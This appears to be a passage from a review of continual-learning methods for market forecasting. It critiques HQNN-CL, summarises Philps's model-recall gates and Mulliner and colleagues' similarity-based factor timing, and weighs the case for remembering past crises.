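*HQNN-CL* (Saeed, Jamil and Ullah, 2026) combines regime labels with EWC, replay and a simulated quantum circuit to forecast four stocks. It assigns the labels by finding the most likely whole sequence of states, so a day's label can again depend on later returns. Even with this possible advantage, its error was within 1% of a plain recurrent network's on the three stocks with full comparison tables. The model predicts a return and applies it to the latest price, which explains why its price forecasts have an $R^2$ of about 0.98 or higher. Repeating the latest price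 would probably score almost as well, but the study does not include that baseline.

Saeed and colleagues also report backward transfer of 0.0000 on all four stocks, but they don't show how much plain sequential training would have forgotten. They write that fixing the depth of the quantum circuit made the Microsoft forecasts worse, but their results table shows a slight improvement. The study is therefore not evidence that EWC or replay helps in markets.

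A regime indicator that investors can observe on the day avoids the smoothing problem. *RegimeFolio* (2025) uses the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices, and reports up to 20% lower forecast error than models that ignore regimes. Its test covers 34 large US companies from 2020 to 2024, a short period with few distinct regimes.

### Recalling old models to pick stocks

Markets have also provided one of the more direct tests of recall against rolling-window retraining. Philps (2020), in *A Temporal Continual Learning Framework for Investment Decisions*, developed continual learning augmentation, which adds a memory of old models to an ordinary forecaster. The forecaster retrains on a sliding window and predicts each stock's return over the next 12 months from its sensitivity to broad market movements. Two gates control the memory:

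- The remember gate watches the forecaster's absolute error. When the error exceeds a threshold, which the method adjusts over time, it stores the current model along with a description of its training data.
- The recall gate measures the distance $D_m$ between the current inputs and the data behind each stored model $m$. It then blends all the models' forecasts, giving model $m$ a weight of $1 - D_m/\sum_k D_k$.

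The blend favors similar models only mildly. With four models at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the least similar model still gets two-thirds the weight of the most similar. The remember gate also reacts late, because nobody knows the error of a 12-month forecast until a year has passed. The recall gate has no such delay because it needs only current inputs.

Philps simulated portfolios of up to 4,500 stocks outside the US from 2003 to 2017. "Long only" means buying the 10% of stocks with the highest forecasts. "Long/short" means also betting against the 10% with the lowest. The table gives the median result of 50 runs.

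| Forecaster | Portfolio | Gain from stored models (points a year) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Long only | 1.85 | 0.08 |
| Linear model | Long only | 1.77 | 0.09 |
| Neural network | Long/short | 4.24 | 0.03 |
| Linear model | Long/short | 5.34 | 0.01 |

These gains over the same forecaster without a memory are sizeable. An equal blend of all the models did worse than weighting them by similarity, so the benefit did not come only from averaging. Using only the most similar model also did worse than blending, which suggests that no old period closely matched the present. However, the 50 runs all replay the same 15 years, so they do not test whether the method would work in a different history.

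A second set of tests, on emerging markets from 2006 to 2017, is weaker. It had five runs per setting and left out trading costs. Stored models improved the median return in every setting, but three of the four versions with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, still lost money.

Mulliner, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Regimes, systematic models and the power of prediction*, recall past months instead of past models. They describe each month by the yearly changes in seven economic and financial variables, scaled by their usual variation over ten years. If $x_{iv}$ is the value of variable $v$ in month $i$, the distance from the present month $T$ is

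$$d_{Ti} = \sqrt{\sum_v (x_{iv} - x_{Tv})^2}$$

The strategy finds the 20% of past months most similar to the present and checks how six well-known investment factors, such as the difference in return between small and large companies, performed afterward. It bets on a factor if its average return after those months was positive, and against it otherwise. It ignores the latest three years so that it does not simply follow recent trends.

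From 1985 to 2024, signals from the most similar months gave the best results and those from the least similar months gave the worst. Betting on the first group and against the second had a Sharpe ratio of 0.82, though LeCompte notes in *History Rhymes Premium?* that this is before trading costs. Similarity therefore seems informative. But holding all six factors earned slightly more than following the most similar months, with much larger losses in crises, so recall reduced risk here more than it raised returns. The investment firm Research Affiliates likewise found that timing factors by the stage of the economy worked less well than using their recent returns and how cheap they were.

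### For and against remembering past crises

The best argument for keeping old crisis data is that a crisis may resemble an earlier crisis more than it resembles the calm months just before it. Capponi and colleagues give this as one reason short windows were not always best in recessions. But a window that reaches from 2008 back to 2001 also includes the calm years between, which recall can skip. When Mulliner and colleagues looked for months similar to January 2009, the closest matches included months from earlier recessions. In one of Philps's simulations, a model stored in July 2006 helped from September 2007 until just after the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers. This example is encouraging, but Philps chose it after the fact, and the run had stored only four models.

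The most basic objection is the small number of repetitions. Three recessions in 27 years give a learner only three examples of a recession, however many daily returns they contain. The recessions also had different causes. The 1990 recession involved an oil shock unlike anything in the data since 1987, while the 2001 recession followed a collapse in technology shares. In 2008, borrowing and funding costs moved outside the range of earlier data, and central banks responded with large-scale asset purchases that changed how markets behaved afterward.

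Investors also learn from past patterns, and their trading can change those patterns, whereas a forecaster's records do not change how a closed factory reopens. Capponi and colleagues cite a study by McLean and Pontiff which found that returns to predictors decline once the predictors become widely known. If a pattern from one crisis becomes famous, investors may trade on it earlier in the next, making the stored model wrong.

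These objections apply more strongly to forecasts of returns than to forecasts of risk. Recalling the high volatility of an old crisis and reducing positions can help a learner even if only the volatility returns, but recalling which stocks rose helps only if much more of the crisis repeats.

One compromise is to keep old models as candidates and use recent losses to decide among them, as MICE does when it mixes its stored contexts with a plain window. Noise also slows this method. Suppose a recalled model explains 5% of the variance of daily returns, which would be an excellent result. Its log-likelihood advantage over a forecast of zero then grows by about 0.026 a day, so it takes around 180 trading days, or over eight months, to reach a likelihood ratio of 100. The 1990 and 2001 recessions, as Capponi and colleagues date them, lasted five and six months. A learner that required such strong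 evidence would start using its old crisis model only after the crisis had ended. To use the model in time, it has to rely on weaker evidence or on the similarity of current conditions to past ones, and it has only a handful of past crises for estimating how reliable either is.
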